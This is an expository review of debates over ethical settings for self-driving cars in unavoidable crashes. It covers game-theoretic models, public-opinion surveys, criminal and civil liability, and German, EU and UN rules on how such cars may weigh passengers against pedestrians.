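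All of this assumes that an insider-first car ranks a collision as better than stopping. Yoo and Slavkovik justify this by saying that such a car treats the delay as worse than the risk of a minor collision. But delay is an inconvenience, and a car designed to protect its passengers has no obvious reason to run somebody over to avoid it. A car with the Ethical Knob at its most egoistic position would still brake for this pedestrian if braking were safe for everyone on board.

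They add that the model concerns cases in which a collision is unavoidable, and that an insider-first car would normally yield at marked crossings and traffic lights. That does not fit their table, in which a collision happens only if both sides go. Stopping can endanger the passengers, as in a carjacking, which Yoo and Slavkovik give as a reason for having insider-first cars. But software that could not tell a robber from someone crossing the road would have to treat both the same way. If insider-first cars ranked stopping above a collision, both types of car would stop for a pedestrian who went first. She could then cross in equilibrium at any value of p, and the threshold would disappear.

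The model also takes p as given. If drivers chose their own settings, p would result from millions of separate choices, none of which would noticeably affect it. An owner with an outsider-first car benefits when other people's insider-first cars make pedestrians wait, since she then drives past as quickly as they do. To hold the share just below 1, a regulator would have to limit who could have which car. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from an Economics Perspective* (Yoo, 2023), the doctoral thesis behind the model, discusses allocating outsider-first cars at random. Owners assigned priorities by lottery would lose the choice that personal settings were supposed to give them.

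### Buyers, manufacturers and lawmakers

The games so far assume the cars are already on the road. In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Feess and Muehlheusser (2024) begin with people's decision whether to switch to a self-driving car. They address the utility paradox, in which a harm-minimising rule leads to deaths by keeping people in ordinary cars. The regulator looks for the "second best" level of passenger protection, meaning the best available given that nobody can make people switch.

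The table uses the same invented country, which would have 1,000 road deaths a year if people did all the driving and 100 if software did. It adds invented figures for the effects of protecting passengers.

| Passenger protection | Share of traffic that is self-driving | Deaths if all traffic were self-driving | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 50% | 100 | 550 |
| **Partial** | 70% | 120 | 384 |
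| **Full** | 75% | 200 | 400 |

Partial protection is best here. Going from partial to full attracts few extra buyers and makes every self-driving car more dangerous to other people.

Feess and Muehlheusser find that a greater safety advantage for self-driving cars can either raise or lower the best level of passenger protection. The example can be changed to show both effects. If the cars became ten times safer and adoption stayed the same, full protection would be best, with 265 deaths against about 308 for partial protection, because each extra buyer would prevent more deaths and favouring passengers would do little harm. But if the improvement persuaded 97% of people to switch whatever the setting, favouring passengers would not attract more buyers, and the best level would be no protection.

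This is a better argument for protecting passengers than the claim that their lives matter more. If the rule takes enough dangerous drivers off the road, pedestrians may be safer too, which would give them a reason to accept it. The regulator would need separate figures for pedestrians, because the total alone doesn't show whether their risk fell, and it could have risen while passengers received most of the benefit.

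Feess and Muehlheusser also find that pedestrians and cyclists take more care when cars give more protection to their passengers. They count this as an additional benefit, and fewer accidents are a good thing. But pedestrians and cyclists take more care because they have more to fear from the cars, and a child or someone with poor sight may not be able to.

Di, Chen and Talley (2019), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, use a three-level game to study how much care manufacturers and human drivers take when self-driving and human-driven cars share the road. A lawmaker first sets how strictly to judge human drivers compared with self-driving cars when dividing the cost of a crash. A manufacturer, knowing this, chooses how good its cars' sensors will be. Human drivers then choose how careful to be. The manufacturer and the drivers each try to keep their own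 costs down, while the lawmaker tries to minimise the total cost of crashes and precautions.

In the main example, drivers take less care around self-driving cars than around other human drivers. As self-driving cars spread, the manufacturer at first makes them safer, and human drivers respond by becoming even less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Crashes and total costs still fall. When self-driving cars make up more than half of traffic, the lawmaker's best choice is to judge them more strictly than human drivers. In another example, the manufacturer cares mostly about saving money on sensors. Its cars then drive less carefully than humans do, so human drivers have to take more care to compensate, and crashes increase at first as the cars spread.

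The liability rule affects who is in danger and who has to be careful, even though nobody in this game chooses a victim. The results come from numerical examples, and Di and colleagues chose the parameters partly to ensure that the game has a single equilibrium. The examples show how liability could change behaviour, but they are not forecasts for any real road.

### Stable is not the same as justified

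Most of the other games have more than one equilibrium. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, in which a self-driving car approaches a father and daughter who are about to cross. The car can keep its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. The game has three equilibria: the car keeps its speed and the family waits, the car stops and the family crosses, or both sides choose at random.

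The car does best if it keeps its speed and the family waits. But if the family crosses anyway, the payoffs are −50 for the car and −100 for the family, so even a small chance of this makes keeping speed a poor choice. If both sides make their most cautious choice, the car stops, the family waits, and neither moves. A sensible driver would slow down in case the family stepped out. Yet slowing down while the family waits is not a Nash equilibrium, because if the family were certain to wait, the car could do better by keeping its speed. Lanzetti and colleagues propose a different kind of equilibrium, in which each player prepares for the worst the other might do within some distance of what the player expects. With a suitable amount of caution, the car slows down in this equilibrium.

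The payoffs need as much scrutiny as the equilibrium. In Yoo and Slavkovik's game, the threshold results entirely from one assumption about whether a collision ranks above a delay for the car. Anyone who wanted pedestrians to wait could build a mathematically correct model with that result by choosing suitable payoffs.

Even if a model has the right payoffs and only one equilibrium, it does not show that the equilibrium is fair. If an armed robber prefers robbing you to leaving you alone, and your best response is to hand over your wallet, neither of you can gain by acting differently, but that does not entitle him to the money. Similarly, if every pedestrian waits because the cars will not stop, the arrangement is stable because anyone who steps out gets hurt. That danger gives pedestrians a good reason to stay on the pavement, but it does not show that the cars should have priority.

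On the narrow road, someone could tell the family of the passenger who died that swerving was her car's best choice, given that the other car held course. The other passenger's family could have been given the same explanation if the cars had settled on the other equilibrium. Explaining why she was the one who died would require defending the rule that made her car swerve. One could defend a fair coin toss because it gave both passengers the same chance, or a rule favouring the fuller car because it saved more people. A rule that lighter cars give way would need a better defence than the fact that every car follows it.

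## What people choose for themselves and for others

Gogoll and Müller expect drivers with a free choice to pick selfish settings, and unselfish drivers to eventually do the same. Defenders of personal settings expect many people to refuse a car that might sacrifice them. Researchers have tested both predictions with surveys, games and simulations, none of which involved a real purchase or crash. Much of the evidence dates from 2015 to 2017, when hardly anyone had ridden in a self-driving car.

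### Approving of one car and buying another

The best-known evidence is *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), which Science in the Classroom reprints with notes as *Driving on autopilot*. In 2015 the three researchers ran six online surveys with 1,928 people in the United States. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid them 25 cents each.

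In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to kill its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from one to a hundred. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger for a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved.

People were less keen to own a car that minimised deaths. In the third survey, 259 people rated how likely they were to buy different models. The median rating was 50 out of 100 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs. It was 19 for the car that minimised deaths, when they imagined it sacrificing them and a relative.

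The fourth survey asked 267 people to divide 100 points among several algorithms three times, according to how moral each was, how comfortable they were with it in other people's cars, and how likely they were to buy a car that used it. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for their own. A car that would swerve into a bystander to save ten scored well on all three. Participants were therefore happy to own a car that minimised deaths, as long as they were not the ones it sacrificed. But 33 points still shows some willingness to buy the car that would sacrifice its passenger, and Gogoll and Müller's argument requires selfish settings to be more than the more common choice.

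### Secret choices, visible choices and votes

In *How virtue signalling makes us better*, Kopecky, Jirout Košová and colleagues (2022) asked 2,769 mostly Czech volunteers to choose among three types of self-driving car. One protected its passengers regardless of the harm to others, one minimised deaths, and one never changed course if doing so would kill somebody. The volunteers chose for themselves and for a child, and voted on which type should be the only legal one.

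| Choice | Protects passengers | Minimises deaths | Does not intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own car, in secret** | 45.2% | 45.2% | 9.6% |
| **Own car, type visible to everyone** | 30.0% | 58.1% | 11.8% |
| **Their child's car, in secret** | 66.6% | 27.9% | 5.6% |
| **Only legal type, secret vote** | 20.6% | 66.9% | 12.5% |

The first and last rows imply that at least about a quarter of the volunteers would secretly buy a car that protected them and also vote to outlaw it. A person can do both without hypocrisy, just as a fishing crew can overfish while its neighbours do and still support a quota for everyone. But the same table shows that more than half of the volunteers would not choose the selfish car for themselves even in secret.

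The 66.9% vote for the harm-minimising car does not show majority support for a mandate. The Czech survey assumed that only one type of car would be legal and asked which it should be, so someone who opposed any such law could still have chosen that car. The vote therefore need not contradict the findings of Bonnefon and colleagues, who asked whether the law should require drivers or cars to make the sacrifice. The 376 participants in their fifth survey accepted such a law more readily for software than for human drivers, but average agreement stayed below 50 out of 100 in every version.

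Of those who chose the harm-minimising car when everyone could see its type, 24% chose the selfish one when their choice was secret. Kopecky and colleagues would prefer the state to decide which types to allow. If owners may choose, Kopecky and colleagues want every car to carry a mark showing its type, with rules that make the mark hard to fake. Concern for reputation would then restrain selfish choices, which the law might otherwise ban or tax.

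It might not restrain parents. Two-thirds of the volunteers wanted a child's car to protect its passengers, and if owners could change the mode from trip to trip, as Contissa and colleagues suggest, many would probably choose that setting whenever a child was on board. The exact percentages may be unreliable because the volunteers were unusually well educated, they saw all five questions on one page, and the survey called the three cars "Tank", "Calculator" and "Knight".

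### When nobody is certain to die

In a real emergency, the harm a car's choice will cause is uncertain. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore replaced certain death with a chance of serious injury or death. In four experiments, participants from Mechanical Turk programmed a car to hit either a tunnel wall, which endangered them, or five pedestrians.

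In the first experiment, the driver and the pedestrians always faced the same risk, which ranged from 10% to 90%. The 94 participants chose the wall less often as the risk rose. A car with a fixed Ethical Knob setting would not reproduce this pattern, because raising both risks together multiplies both weighted harms by the same factor, so the car would make the same choice at 10% as at 90%. A driver who sets the knob with small risks in mind may therefore get a car that is more altruistic than she would want when the risks are high.

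The second experiment varied the two risks separately. The 276 participants chose the wall more often when the driver's risk was lower or the pedestrians' risk was higher. In the third experiment, 111 people said how high the pedestrians' risk would have to be before they switched to the wall. The average switching point rose with the driver's risk but always stayed below it.

With five pedestrians, a car that minimised expected harm would switch once each pedestrian's risk exceeded a fifth of the driver's. A driver who switched only when the two risks were equal would value her own life five times as much as each of theirs. The average switching points imply a ratio below five, or a dial position below about 0.83. This weighting may still be selfish, but it is far from protecting the driver regardless of the harm to others.

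### Whether selfish drivers make others selfish

The fourth experiment comes closest to testing Gogoll and Müller's crowding-out premise. De Melo and colleagues set the driver's risk at 90% and the pedestrians' at 10%, 50% or 90%. Some of the 200 participants read that 55%, 70% and 85% of people in earlier studies had chosen the wall at those three levels. Others read that 5%, 20% and 35% had. After each round, participants also saw the choices of three supposed other drivers, which a computer script generated to match what they had read.

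Participants chose the wall more often when other people seemed to do so. But many still chose it when most others did not, contrary to the game-theoretic prediction that everybody ends up selfish. The influence of others was modest, explaining about 6% of the variation in choices that other factors did not explain. The second experiment had tested for this influence earlier and found no significant effect.

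This is only a partial test, because resentment at being exploited has little time to build over three rounds. The participant was also never one of the pedestrians, so the other drivers' choices did not endanger her. She may just have copied what seemed normal. De Melo and colleagues also label every choice of the wall "utilitarian", even when it leads to more expected injuries. When the driver's risk is 90% and each of the five pedestrians' is 10%, hitting the wall leads to 0.9 expected injuries and hitting the pedestrians to 0.5. Some participants who seemed selfish may therefore have been minimising harm, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote.

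Even if people are more likely to choose a selfish setting when others do, the choice need not spread to everybody. In an invented example, 30% of drivers would choose a selfish setting if nobody else did, and 60% would if everybody else did, with the share rising evenly in between. Once 30% are selfish, the share rises to 39%, then to about 42%, and settles at about 43%. Selfish settings can become universal only if practically everyone would choose one when everyone else had, and De Melo's participants did not behave that way.

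Gogoll and Müller could accept this and still want a common rule, because in their three-person crash even a few selfish settings cause deaths. But they would have to weigh those deaths against the drawbacks of a mandate, instead of assuming that free choice leads to the worst outcome.

### Would a common rule keep buyers away?

One drawback of requiring self-driving cars to minimise deaths would be lower sales. In the sixth of Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys, 393 people rated how likely they would be to buy a self-driving car. The median was 59 out of 100 if the government did not require the car to minimise deaths, and 21 if it did. Takaguchi and colleagues later found a similar reluctance in Britain and Japan. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a mandate might increase deaths overall, but they warn that they surveyed people at the very start of a public debate and that opinions may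 change.

Surveys like this describe a fatal crash and then ask people whether they would buy the car, but car buyers would normally consider other things too. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, gave 1,032 people in South Korea a choice among hypothetical cars that differed in price, yearly accident probability, who was responsible for an accident, how far the algorithm was personalised, and whether the car protected the driver or pedestrians.

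Whom the car protected had no significant effect on how attractive people found it. A lower risk of accidents made it much more attractive, and so did holding manufacturers or software developers responsible instead of drivers. If real buyers behave this way, a harm-minimising rule would deter few of them, and a government worried about sales should pay more attention to accident rates and liability.

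However, buyers can have strong preferences even when the average effect is near zero. If half of them would pay $1,000 extra for a car that protected the driver and the other half would pay the same for one that protected pedestrians, the average would be zero although everybody cared. A rule favouring pedestrians would still put off half the market. Kim and colleagues did find that preferences differed, with men, city dwellers and people on lower incomes more likely to prefer cars that protect the driver.

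People may also value making the decision themselves, whichever option they would choose. *Analysis of autonomous vehicle buyer's decisions* (Kim, 2025) reports a virtual-reality experiment in which participants preferred to decide for themselves. They trusted the car more and were more willing to buy it when they could. According to Asia Business Daily's *Can We Trust AI Decisions in Autonomous Vehicles?*, the 48 participants had five seconds to respond when a sinkhole opened in the road. They could go straight and die, turn right and endanger three pedestrians, or turn left and endanger two people in an oncoming vehicle.

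The experiment supports Contissa and colleagues' hope that choice makes people readier to accept the cars, but it tested a choice made in the middle of an emergency. With a personal ethics setting, people would choose months earlier, perhaps on a screen at the dealer's, and they may value that choice much less. Sales could show whether they do if some manufacturers offered a setting and others did not, although price and brand would also affect what people bought.

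### Who people think should choose

In June 2014, soon after publishing Millar's article on the mountain-road case, Robohub asked its readers who should decide how the car responds. Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014) reports that 44% chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers, and 12% manufacturers or designers. Asked to imagine being the passenger, 64% said the car should drive on and kill the child, and 36% said it should swerve and kill the passenger.

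The poll is weak evidence for driver choice. About 113 people answered, 93 of them men, and all had chosen to take part. Many had probably just read Millar's case for letting the passenger decide. Roughly 50 people chose the passenger and 37 chose lawmakers, a difference that could easily be chance. The passenger option also fell short of a majority, even though the question asked readers to imagine themselves as the passenger.

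Who chooses may also matter less than both sides assume. In their second experiment, de Melo and colleagues asked some participants to choose as the car's owner and others as its manufacturer, and found no significant difference between the two groups' choices. But a participant playing a manufacturer has no customers to lose, so a real company might well choose differently.

### Choosing between strangers

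Most people affected by a common rule would be strangers to the person voting on it. The Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016, collected about 40 million choices between victims from 2.3 million people. Its users strongly preferred to spare people over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old, but they favoured pedestrians over passengers only slightly (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024, *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*).

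Users of the website had to choose who would die. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray suspected that many would rather not choose, so they ran studies that added the option of treating both sides equally. When people had to choose between a child and an elderly person, 96% would spare the child. With the extra option, 22% would spare the child and 77% preferred equal treatment. But that option did not mention killing, so some people may have thought that nobody would die. When Bigman and Gray made the death explicit in a second study, 39% would spare the child and 61% preferred equal treatment.

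In the study by Paulo and colleagues, which offered specific rules such as inaction instead of "equal" treatment, 59% would spare the child. Across these versions of the question, support for putting the child first was 96%, 22%, 39% and 59%. The samples differed, but a legislator who wanted to follow public opinion would first have to decide which version to rely on. The answers about age also don't carry over to social status. When the choice was between a doctor and a homeless person, 74% of participants in the same study chose one of the impartial rules.

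The direction of the swerve matters too. In *Should it stay, or swerve?*, Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024) surveyed a representative sample of 1,317 people in Sweden in 2017. Respondents judged, as impartial spectators, whether a car should hit a rock that falls in front of it, killing everyone on board, or swerve and kill the people on a pedestrian crossing. They chose to sacrifice the passengers 78% of the time, 61% when the pedestrians were crossing on a red light, and 89% when the pedestrians were children.

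In the Swedish study, a car that stays on course kills its own passengers, whereas in Bonnefon and colleagues' cases it hits the pedestrians. The Swedish result may therefore reflect reluctance to steer into people who were safe, as well as sympathy for pedestrians. On average, respondents would have the car kill a lone pedestrian only if it carried about four or more passengers. Beyond the first pedestrian, each additional pedestrian counted about as much as each additional passenger. The extra weight given to the first pedestrian resembles Hübner and White's protection for uninvolved people, except that Hübner and White would not lift that protection for any number of passengers. Only about 20% of respondents always saved the larger group, so Gogoll and Müller's rule had few consistent supporters even among people who were not choosing for themselves.

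### Turning answers into a formula

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), at Utrecht University and the Dutch research organisation TNO, tried to turn public preferences into something a car could calculate. For *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, they recruited 89 people, mostly students, and gave each 24 choices between two outcomes. The outcomes differed in physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility and stage of life, the legality of the car's action, and environmental damage.

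The resulting formula first sorts outcomes into a low-harm group (no injury or a minor one) and a high-harm group (a serious injury or death). If only one outcome is in the low-harm group, the car picks it. If both are in the same group, the car compares weighted sums of all six features. Engineers also use rankings with tolerance bands, but the bands here are so wide that a death and a serious injury tie at the first step.

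The first version of the model for severe cases scores a serious injury at 0.455 and a death at −0.697, a difference of about 1.15. Any breach of traffic law by the car lowers the score by at least 1.24. Other things being equal, the car would therefore kill somebody without breaking the law rather than commit a minor traffic offence and seriously injure them. Yet every participant said that physical harm should always count, and only 13% said this about legality. Gros and colleagues later simplified the model because many of its weights were too closely correlated to separate, but they kept the two wide bands.

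Participants in the main experiment never chose between a low-harm outcome and a high-harm one, so the formula's first step is based on a pilot study. The simplified weights correctly predicted 63.8% of choices between two outcomes, compared with about 50% for guessing. Agreement among participants was 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gros and colleagues present the formula as a starting point and want to keep revising it with public feedback. Better data might improve the predictions but would not make people agree, and a formula fitted to everyone's answers can still give many people a car that does what they think is wrong.

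### Popularity and justification

The philosopher John Harris rejects consulting people in this way. "Majorities are not necessarily right," he writes of the Moral Machine, which he compares to settling whether the world is flat by asking people what they would like the answer to be. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair reply that majorities are not usually wrong either, that moral philosophers' intuitions have not proved more reliable than other people's, and that democratic laws often follow public preferences within constitutional limits.

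They make an exception for votes against an identifiable minority. If 70% of a population were elderly and voted for cars to spare the elderly, the size of the majority would not make the rule fair to the young. The same reasoning applies to a vote to protect passengers first in a country where most people ride in cars and a few can only walk.

Surveys are still useful to a regulator, who needs to know whether people will buy the cars, tamper with them or campaign against them. But preferences can change for reasons unrelated to a rule's fairness. De Melo and colleagues suggest that media campaigns about social norms could change what drivers choose. If advertising raised support for protecting passengers from 40% to 60%, pedestrians would have no better reason to accept the risk than before.

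## Who answers for the driver's setting, and what the law permits

A regulator first has to decide whether to let a self-driving car onto the road. If a driver's selfish setting later kills a pedestrian, a prosecutor has to decide whether the driver committed a crime, and the pedestrian's family may sue her. Both may ask why the manufacturer offered the setting. The driver can't defend herself by saying that most people would have chosen the same setting, but a court may still excuse a choice that no regulator would approve in advance.

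### Three kinds of car in the standard crashes

In each of the three standard crashes, staying on course kills whoever is ahead. Contissa and colleagues worked out how criminal law would treat each crash if the car had a human driver who did not create the danger, if its manufacturer had programmed the response, and if it had the Ethical Knob.

| Who dies if the car stays, or if it swerves | Human driver | Preprogrammed car | Car with the knob |
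|---|---|---|---|
| **Several pedestrians, or one passer-by** | May stay on course, because letting people die differs from killing | Programmer probably has no defence for staying on course | Knob has no effect, and the car should minimise deaths |
| **One pedestrian, or the passenger** | May stay on course out of necessity | Programmer has a defence only where necessity covers people who are not in danger themselves | Necessity may excuse a passenger who puts herself first |
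| **Several pedestrians, or the passenger** | May stay on course out of necessity | Programmer has no defence for staying on course | Necessity may excuse a passenger who puts herself first |

In the passer-by case, the human driver's defence is that she only let the car continue on its course. A programmer or passenger who picks a setting in advance does not have that defence.

The other two cases depend on the necessity defence, which can justify or excuse a harm done to avert a present danger. Countries define it differently, but Contissa and colleagues identify two common requirements. The person who acts must face a present danger of serious bodily harm that she did not voluntarily cause and cannot otherwise avoid. Her act must also be proportionate to that danger. A passenger heading for a wall faces such a danger. The programmer may be far from the car and in no danger himself, and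 his instruction saves one stranger by killing another. Some legal systems may extend the defence to a rescuer like him, but this is controversial when he is protecting neither himself nor his family.

The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio argued in 2017 that cars should not be programmed to minimise deaths, because the law does not generally allow anyone to kill an innocent person to save others. In the best-known English case, from 1884, a court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy. It refused to accept necessity as a defence even though the sailors' own lives were in danger, which made them more like the passenger than the programmer. So a passenger in England who chose a selfish setting might not have the defence that Contissa and colleagues expect, though a prosecutor could find it hard to prove murder against someone who had only turned a dial.

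### An excuse after the fact

Lawyers distinguish a justification, which makes an act lawful, from an excuse, which spares the person punishment although the act was wrong. The Crown commuted the two sailors' death sentences to six months in prison, but this did not allow shipping companies to write rules on whom to kill for food.

In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) finds the same distinction in an early German discussion of a car crash. In 1915 the jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who can't stop in time and can only choose whether to hit the people ahead or those on either side. Kohler asked whether the law should punish the driver, and answered "certainly not". As Kirchmair points out, Kohler was judging one person after the event, so his answer doesn't settle what a legislature should have programmed into every car.

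If choosing a setting in advance removes the excuse of merely letting the car run on, it may well weaken the legal case for the knob too. Contissa and colleagues apply the necessity defence, which is meant for emergencies, to a choice made beforehand. They argue that it can still apply because the passenger's life is at stake when the setting takes effect, and she anticipated this when she chose it. A defender could add that the setting hurts nobody until the danger is present. But the law is lenient with people in mortal danger partly because fear and lack of time leave them little real choice, and a passenger choosing a setting at home is neither frightened nor hurried. Criminal law also tends to treat a planned killing as worse than a sudden one.

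The proportionality requirement is also a problem when several pedestrians die to save one passenger. Contissa and colleagues say that necessity covers the human driver in this case, but they don't explain how several deaths can be proportionate to saving one life. They question whether necessity could still apply at extreme settings, such as 0.99 on the dial, where the passenger's risk of death may be as low as 2%.

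They argue that a factory setting that always protects the passenger would be unjustifiable in any jurisdiction when several pedestrians would die. If the passenger can choose that setting with a dial instead, they expect the manufacturer to have no more liability in principle than the maker of an ordinary car, unless the dial allows an illegal choice. But if necessity only excuses the passenger, her choice is still unlawful. In a legal system like Germany's, the excuse protects the person in danger but not those who helped her, so a manufacturer that supplied the selfish setting might have no defence even though its customer did.

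### Damages and premiums

A passenger who escapes punishment may still have to pay compensation. Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings, or to cover less, because these settings make other people more likely to get hurt.

The extra charge might be tiny. In an invented example, a selfish setting changes the outcome of a crash once in ten million years of driving, when it saves the passenger and kills two pedestrians. If the insurer pays $3 million for each death, the setting adds an average of 60 cents a year to the cost of insuring each car. Charging drivers that amount would cover the compensation but hardly discourage anyone. To change people's choices, a government would probably have to add a tax or fine far larger than the insurer's charge.

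If the dial also controlled how close the car passes to cyclists, an insurer with claims from a million cars could compare cars on selfish settings with the rest and set premiums accordingly.

### Lin's objections and a limit on selfishness

*Here's a Terrible Idea* (Lin, 2014) begins with why a carmaker might want adjustable settings. If a car takes control from its driver and swerves, saving five people and killing one, the manufacturer's software has directly caused that death. If the car does nothing, people can blame the manufacturer for ignoring five people it could have saved. If the customer chooses the setting, the manufacturer seems to escape blame in both cases.

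Lin objects that passing the decision to the customer does not make it the right decision, that customers could use the settings to target kinds of people they dislike, and that the manufacturer would still have to answer for the options it offered.

The objection about the right decision applies to every other answer too, since a parliament or an engineer can also choose badly. It refutes the claim that the dial removes the moral problem, but Millar claimed only that the passenger is the right person to decide. The objection about targeting is serious, but a regulator can meet most of it by banning options that mention race, gender or age. A ban would not guarantee equal treatment, because Hölzer notes that sensors have more trouble detecting small people such as children, and that training data may contain too few examples of some groups. Engineers can reduce these effects but not eliminate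 them, and the manufacturer would have to answer for them whatever the driver chose.

The legal threshold for selfishness that Contissa and colleagues want would partly answer the objection about the manufacturer. They do not propose a figure, but the dial's formula shows what a given threshold would mean in practice. Suppose a legislature decided that a car may let one person outside die for certain only if saving that person would give the passenger at least a 50% risk of death. The passenger's life could then count at most twice as much as anyone else's, which caps the dial at two-thirds. With three pedestrians in the road, a car set to that maximum would sacrifice its passenger, even though Contissa and colleagues think the law would excuse a human driver who saved herself.

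Kirchmair argues that laws for software need numbers like this, because a program can't follow a general phrase the way a person can. A manufacturer that offered only positions below the legal limit would have a strong answer to Lin. But the legislature would then have decided how much a passenger may favour herself, and drivers would choose only within that limit.

### Germany and the European Union

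Germany was the first country to pass a comprehensive law on self-driving cars. A 2017 report by an ethics commission under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, laid the groundwork for it. According to Kirchmair, the commission's rules put human life above animals and property and prohibit any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. They also forbid "offsetting" victims against one another and bar people who help create traffic risks from sacrificing people who are not involved. This last rule is close to Hübner and White's protection for bystanders.

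The commission's members could not agree on the reasons. In one passage of its report, the commission accepts that minimising the number of victims could be in everybody's interest if it reduces every road user's risk equally before anyone knows who the victims will be. This is essentially Gogoll and Müller's argument. The commission then refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, but allows that minimising harm may be permissible when all of these people are already in immediate danger.

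The 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving adopted only part of this. It requires an accident-avoidance system that avoids and reduces harm, gives human life the highest priority, and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. It neither forbids offsetting nor requires the car to save the larger group. A 2022 decree added that if a car can protect its occupants only by endangering other people, it must not rank those people's protection below that of the occupants. The Mercedes-Benz manager's promise to save the person in the car first prompted this rule.

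The EU has similar rules for type-approval, the official approval that a vehicle model needs before sale. Under a 2022 European Commission regulation, a fully automated vehicle facing an unavoidable risk to human life may not weigh people by personal characteristics or put its occupants ahead of people outside. Its strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should take account of how vulnerable each road user is.

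Neither set of rules mentions a setting that the driver chooses, but both restrict what any setting could do.

| Setting | Position under the German and EU rules |
|---|---|
| **Spare the young before the old** | Unlawful |
| **Protect passengers before people outside** | Unlawful |
| **Minimise deaths** | Unclear |
| **Protect people outside before passengers** | Not expressly forbidden |

The rule about occupants forbids dial positions above 0.5, which rank the passenger above people outside, but it does not stop a passenger from ranking herself lower. A European manufacturer could therefore offer at most a dial that runs from 0 to 0.5. A court might still excuse a human driver who harmed a pedestrian to save herself, but a manufacturer could not get approval for a car that did the same for a passenger on her instructions.

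Even the altruistic settings on the dial are legally uncertain. The German commission held that nobody may impose a duty on people to sacrifice themselves for others. A passenger travelling alone can choose that sacrifice without imposing it on anyone, but an owner with friends or children aboard would be choosing for them too. The EU regulation also requires the car to minimise risks to its occupants as well as to other road users, so an approval authority could reasonably object to a setting that sacrificed a passenger's life to spare a pedestrian a smaller risk.

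The EU rules apply to few cars so far, because the EU limits approvals to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the type-approval rules in March 2026. A text on the Norwegian site Europalov shows that the plan was to lift this limit first for automated parking, where cars move very slowly and a choice between lives is unlikely.

### Kirchmair's case for a fuller law

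Kirchmair, a legal scholar at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, thinks the German Act leaves too much open. He argues from Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life and obliges states to take reasonable precautions against deadly dangers. He concludes that a state can't leave crash choices to companies or private individuals, who may make life-and-death decisions only in emergencies, such as when their own lives are at stake.

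Contissa and colleagues rely on the same exception, but they disagree with Kirchmair about whether a passenger who sets a dial beforehand is acting in an emergency. Kirchmair's view fits the purpose of the exception better, because setting a dial is a calm decision that a legislature could make instead.

He does not think Article 2 settles what the law should be. If the law stopped cars from minimising deaths, the state would let a larger group die when it could have saved them, but if the law required cars to minimise deaths, the state would be responsible for killing the smaller group. Choosing at random would kill more people than minimising deaths, and if the law didn't address the question, manufacturers would decide. On balance he leans towards protecting the larger group.

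Most German legal scholars reject this, because the constitution makes human dignity inviolable. Germany's Constitutional Court had already held that the state may not shoot down a hijacked aircraft with innocent people on board to save others. Kirchmair replies that shooting down an aircraft means certain death for everyone on board, whereas a car's choice is usually between different probabilities of harm. He cites the Moscow theatre siege, in which the authorities used a potentially lethal gas on the hostage-takers and hostages. The European Court of Human Rights did not find that this violated the right to life, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving.

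Kirchmair concedes that the gas was also meant to save the hostages. This concession matters because a man on the pavement gains nothing when a car swerves towards him. The argument from probabilities can justify exposing one person to a small risk to save several others, but it does not support Kirchmair's suggestion that the duty to protect life may favour the larger group even when death for the smaller one is almost certain. That situation is much closer to the case of the hijacked aircraft.

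### Hölzer's reply and the rule on swerving

In his review of the book that Kirchmair later wrote with Norbert Paulo, Hölzer objects that their proposals pay too little attention to engineering. Hölzer works on driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz, although he wrote the review as a doctoral candidate. He points to UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane by themselves but can ask a human to take over. It allows such a car to swerve only under three conditions:

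- Swerving is at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking.
- It does not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path.
- It does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

Under these conditions, the Ethical Knob's setting would have almost no effect on what the car does. In the passer-by case, swerving is unlawful because the car would hit the passer-by. In the other two cases, swerving would kill the passenger, so it is less safe for her than braking. The car therefore has to brake in its lane in all three cases, whether its passenger is an egoist or an altruist. The wording of the safety condition does not obviously support comparing the total danger to everybody, though on that reading the car would be allowed to swerve and kill one passenger to save several pedestrians.

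Hölzer concludes that every car should brake by default until software can reliably estimate the risks of swerving. He argues that the German Act requires much the same, since a car can't be said to reduce harm by swerving unless it can foresee the result. A possible reply, from Kirchmair's earlier article, is that a car that never redirects abandons the larger group, which the state must also justify. Hölzer's justification rests on uncertainty, so it weakens as sensors and predictions improve.

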